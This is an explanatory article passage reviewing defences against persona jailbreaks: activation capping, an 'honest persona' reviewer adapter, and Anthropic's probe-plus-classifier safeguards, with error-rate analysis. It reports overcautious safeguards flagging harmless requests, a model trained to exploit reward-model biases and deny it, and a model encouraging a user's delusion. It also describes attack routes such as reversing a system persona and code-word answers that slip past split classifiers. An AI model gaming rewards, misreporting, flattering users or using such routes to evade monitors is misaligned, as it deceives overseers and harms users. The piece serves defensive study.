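The results are evidence against the broad claim that a good persona makes bad behaviour more likely. They are weaker evidence about a user who knows about the defence, because the jailbreaks weren't written to exploit it. Such a user could ask for the exact reverse of the character in the system message. To test this, researchers would need to send the same request with and without the good character's description and see whether the description helps the attack.

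### Holding the model near the assistant

A defence inside the model gives the user no description to reverse. *The Assistant Axis* proposes activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from its assistant persona. At each token, it edits the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and h · v is the activation's position along it. A higher value is closer to the assistant. The threshold τ is the lowest position the edit allows, so the "cap" is actually a floor. If the position is above τ, the "min" term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the edit adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

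Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 4. An activation of (6, 3) is already high enough and stays the same. An activation of (1, 3) is three units too low, so it becomes (4, 3). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount, even though the first is already high enough.

To choose the threshold, the researchers measured positions in 912,000 answers, some from the ordinary assistant and others from characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the assistant's average position. The edit helped only when they applied it to several layers at once. They used eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

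*The Assistant Axis* reports that capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in these two models. Capping did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. But a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the best of many settings by their results on these tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

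Capping may also help when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen encouraged the belief. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or character acting, where capping is likely to hurt performance most. When the researchers capped Qwen in the conversation about insider trading, it still played the broker but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. That is good for safety, but a novelist might find the broker unconvincing. Capping could also make the brutal critic less harsh.

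Capping may do little against a persona that already resembles the assistant, such as a threat analyst, because the model might never fall below the threshold while playing it. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which the model's developer has but its customers usually don't. The researchers describe using it in a real product as an open problem.

### A second character that reviews the answer

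In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a second character, the "honest persona", to report on the model's answer without changing it. They store this character in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off.

The adapter stays off while the main model writes its answer. The software then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to check the answer for a particular kind of problem. The honest persona writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. The software removes this review before the conversation continues, so the honest persona can't change how the main model behaves.

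To create the training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two system messages each, one neutral and one likely to cause a problem. For example, a user might ask for a review of an essay while the second message tells the model to avoid upsetting them. Claude saw the answers to both versions, so it could judge how the instruction had changed the review. It then wrote the reports that the honest persona learned to produce. This training should help expose answers like the chatbot's gushing review of the friend's novel.

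The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to misbehave. It exploited invented biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for mentioning a country's population in brackets, and denied doing so when asked. A reader who didn't know about the biases would have trouble recognising them. Half the answers in the test showed one of these biases and half showed none.

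| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Best honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the 96% with a baseline of nearly 0%, but that baseline is the share of biased answers caught. On the measure that gives 96%, the misbehaving model scores 50% by passing every answer. An ordinary Llama reading the same answers scores 72.2%, so the improvement to 96.0% is still large. Some of the reviews also named the invented biases, which suggests that the honest persona was using the model's internal knowledge and not just reacting to odd wording.

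A version trained without any examples of this type of misbehaviour also scored 96.0%, so the skill carried over to a new problem. But in separate tests on smaller models, the honest persona was very poor at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented figure as false, so the honest persona would have nothing to report.

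The review failed 4.7% of clean answers, which would be a problem in ordinary use. If one answer in 100 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about five out of six FAIL verdicts would be false alarms. The verdicts add no refusals or fiction until someone acts on them. A developer could use them to choose answers for closer inspection, but withholding every failed answer would block nearly one clean answer in 20.

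The adapter takes extra computation, since the most accurate versions have to process the whole conversation again with it on. A variant that needs less computation reuses the main model's calculations, but its average accuracy was only 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. Training and running the adapter also require access to the model itself.

These results concern concealed misbehaviour, so they don't show how well the honest persona would catch a harmful answer in a role-play. In a separate test, the persona resisted attacks aimed at the main model better than attacks aimed at the persona itself.

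### A classifier that ignores who is speaking

A classifier can judge an answer by its content, whichever character gives it. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. An answer with instructions for making one of those chemicals breaks the rules whether it comes from the assistant or from a villain.

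Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. One classifier read only the user's input and another read only the model's output, so an answer in harmless-sounding code words could get through even when the input made their meaning clear.

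Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. This was more robust but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they screened every exchange with a lightweight check and sent only suspicious ones to the more computationally intensive classifier.

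In the final system, the cheap check is a probe, which calculates a score for harmfulness from activations the model has already computed. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Training the probe on whole conversations creates a difficulty that matters for fiction. Suppose two stories have the same innocent opening, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore weight each token's error by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

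weight of token t = exp(score at t) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A token scoring +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one scoring −3. The probe can therefore rate the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm incurs a heavy one. During training, each score is also an average over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to stop a story.

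To test the systems, the researchers asked people to find one jailbreak that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computation, compared with previous generation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
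| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because high-risk jailbreaks are so rare. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 of them on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate.

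The testers found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. They had found none for the two-stage classifiers either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the testing programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools. One round of testing without such a jailbreak is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that none exists.

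The study doesn't report a separate success rate for role-play. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its final answer. The earlier experiments on role-play partly support this, since the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but faded where the answer began. The probe keeps reading activations as the answer continues, so it doesn't rely only on the point where the answer begins.

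This should also help against a good-cop bad-cop prompt. If the good cop refuses and the bad cop then starts giving dangerous instructions, the system can still stop the answer at that point. But it detects only the kinds of content its rules cover. A classifier for weapons wouldn't stop a character from writing propaganda, and it wouldn't stop the brutal critic either.

The 0.05% in the table comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless requests, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%. But the paper's rate includes all flagged requests, some of which may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless ones could be lower. The improvement is much smaller when compared with the previous generation's rate, which the table lists as 0.073%.

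An average also doesn't show which users have their harmless requests flagged most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced a change that, in the company's tests, led to about 85% fewer switches to a less capable model on biology questions. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
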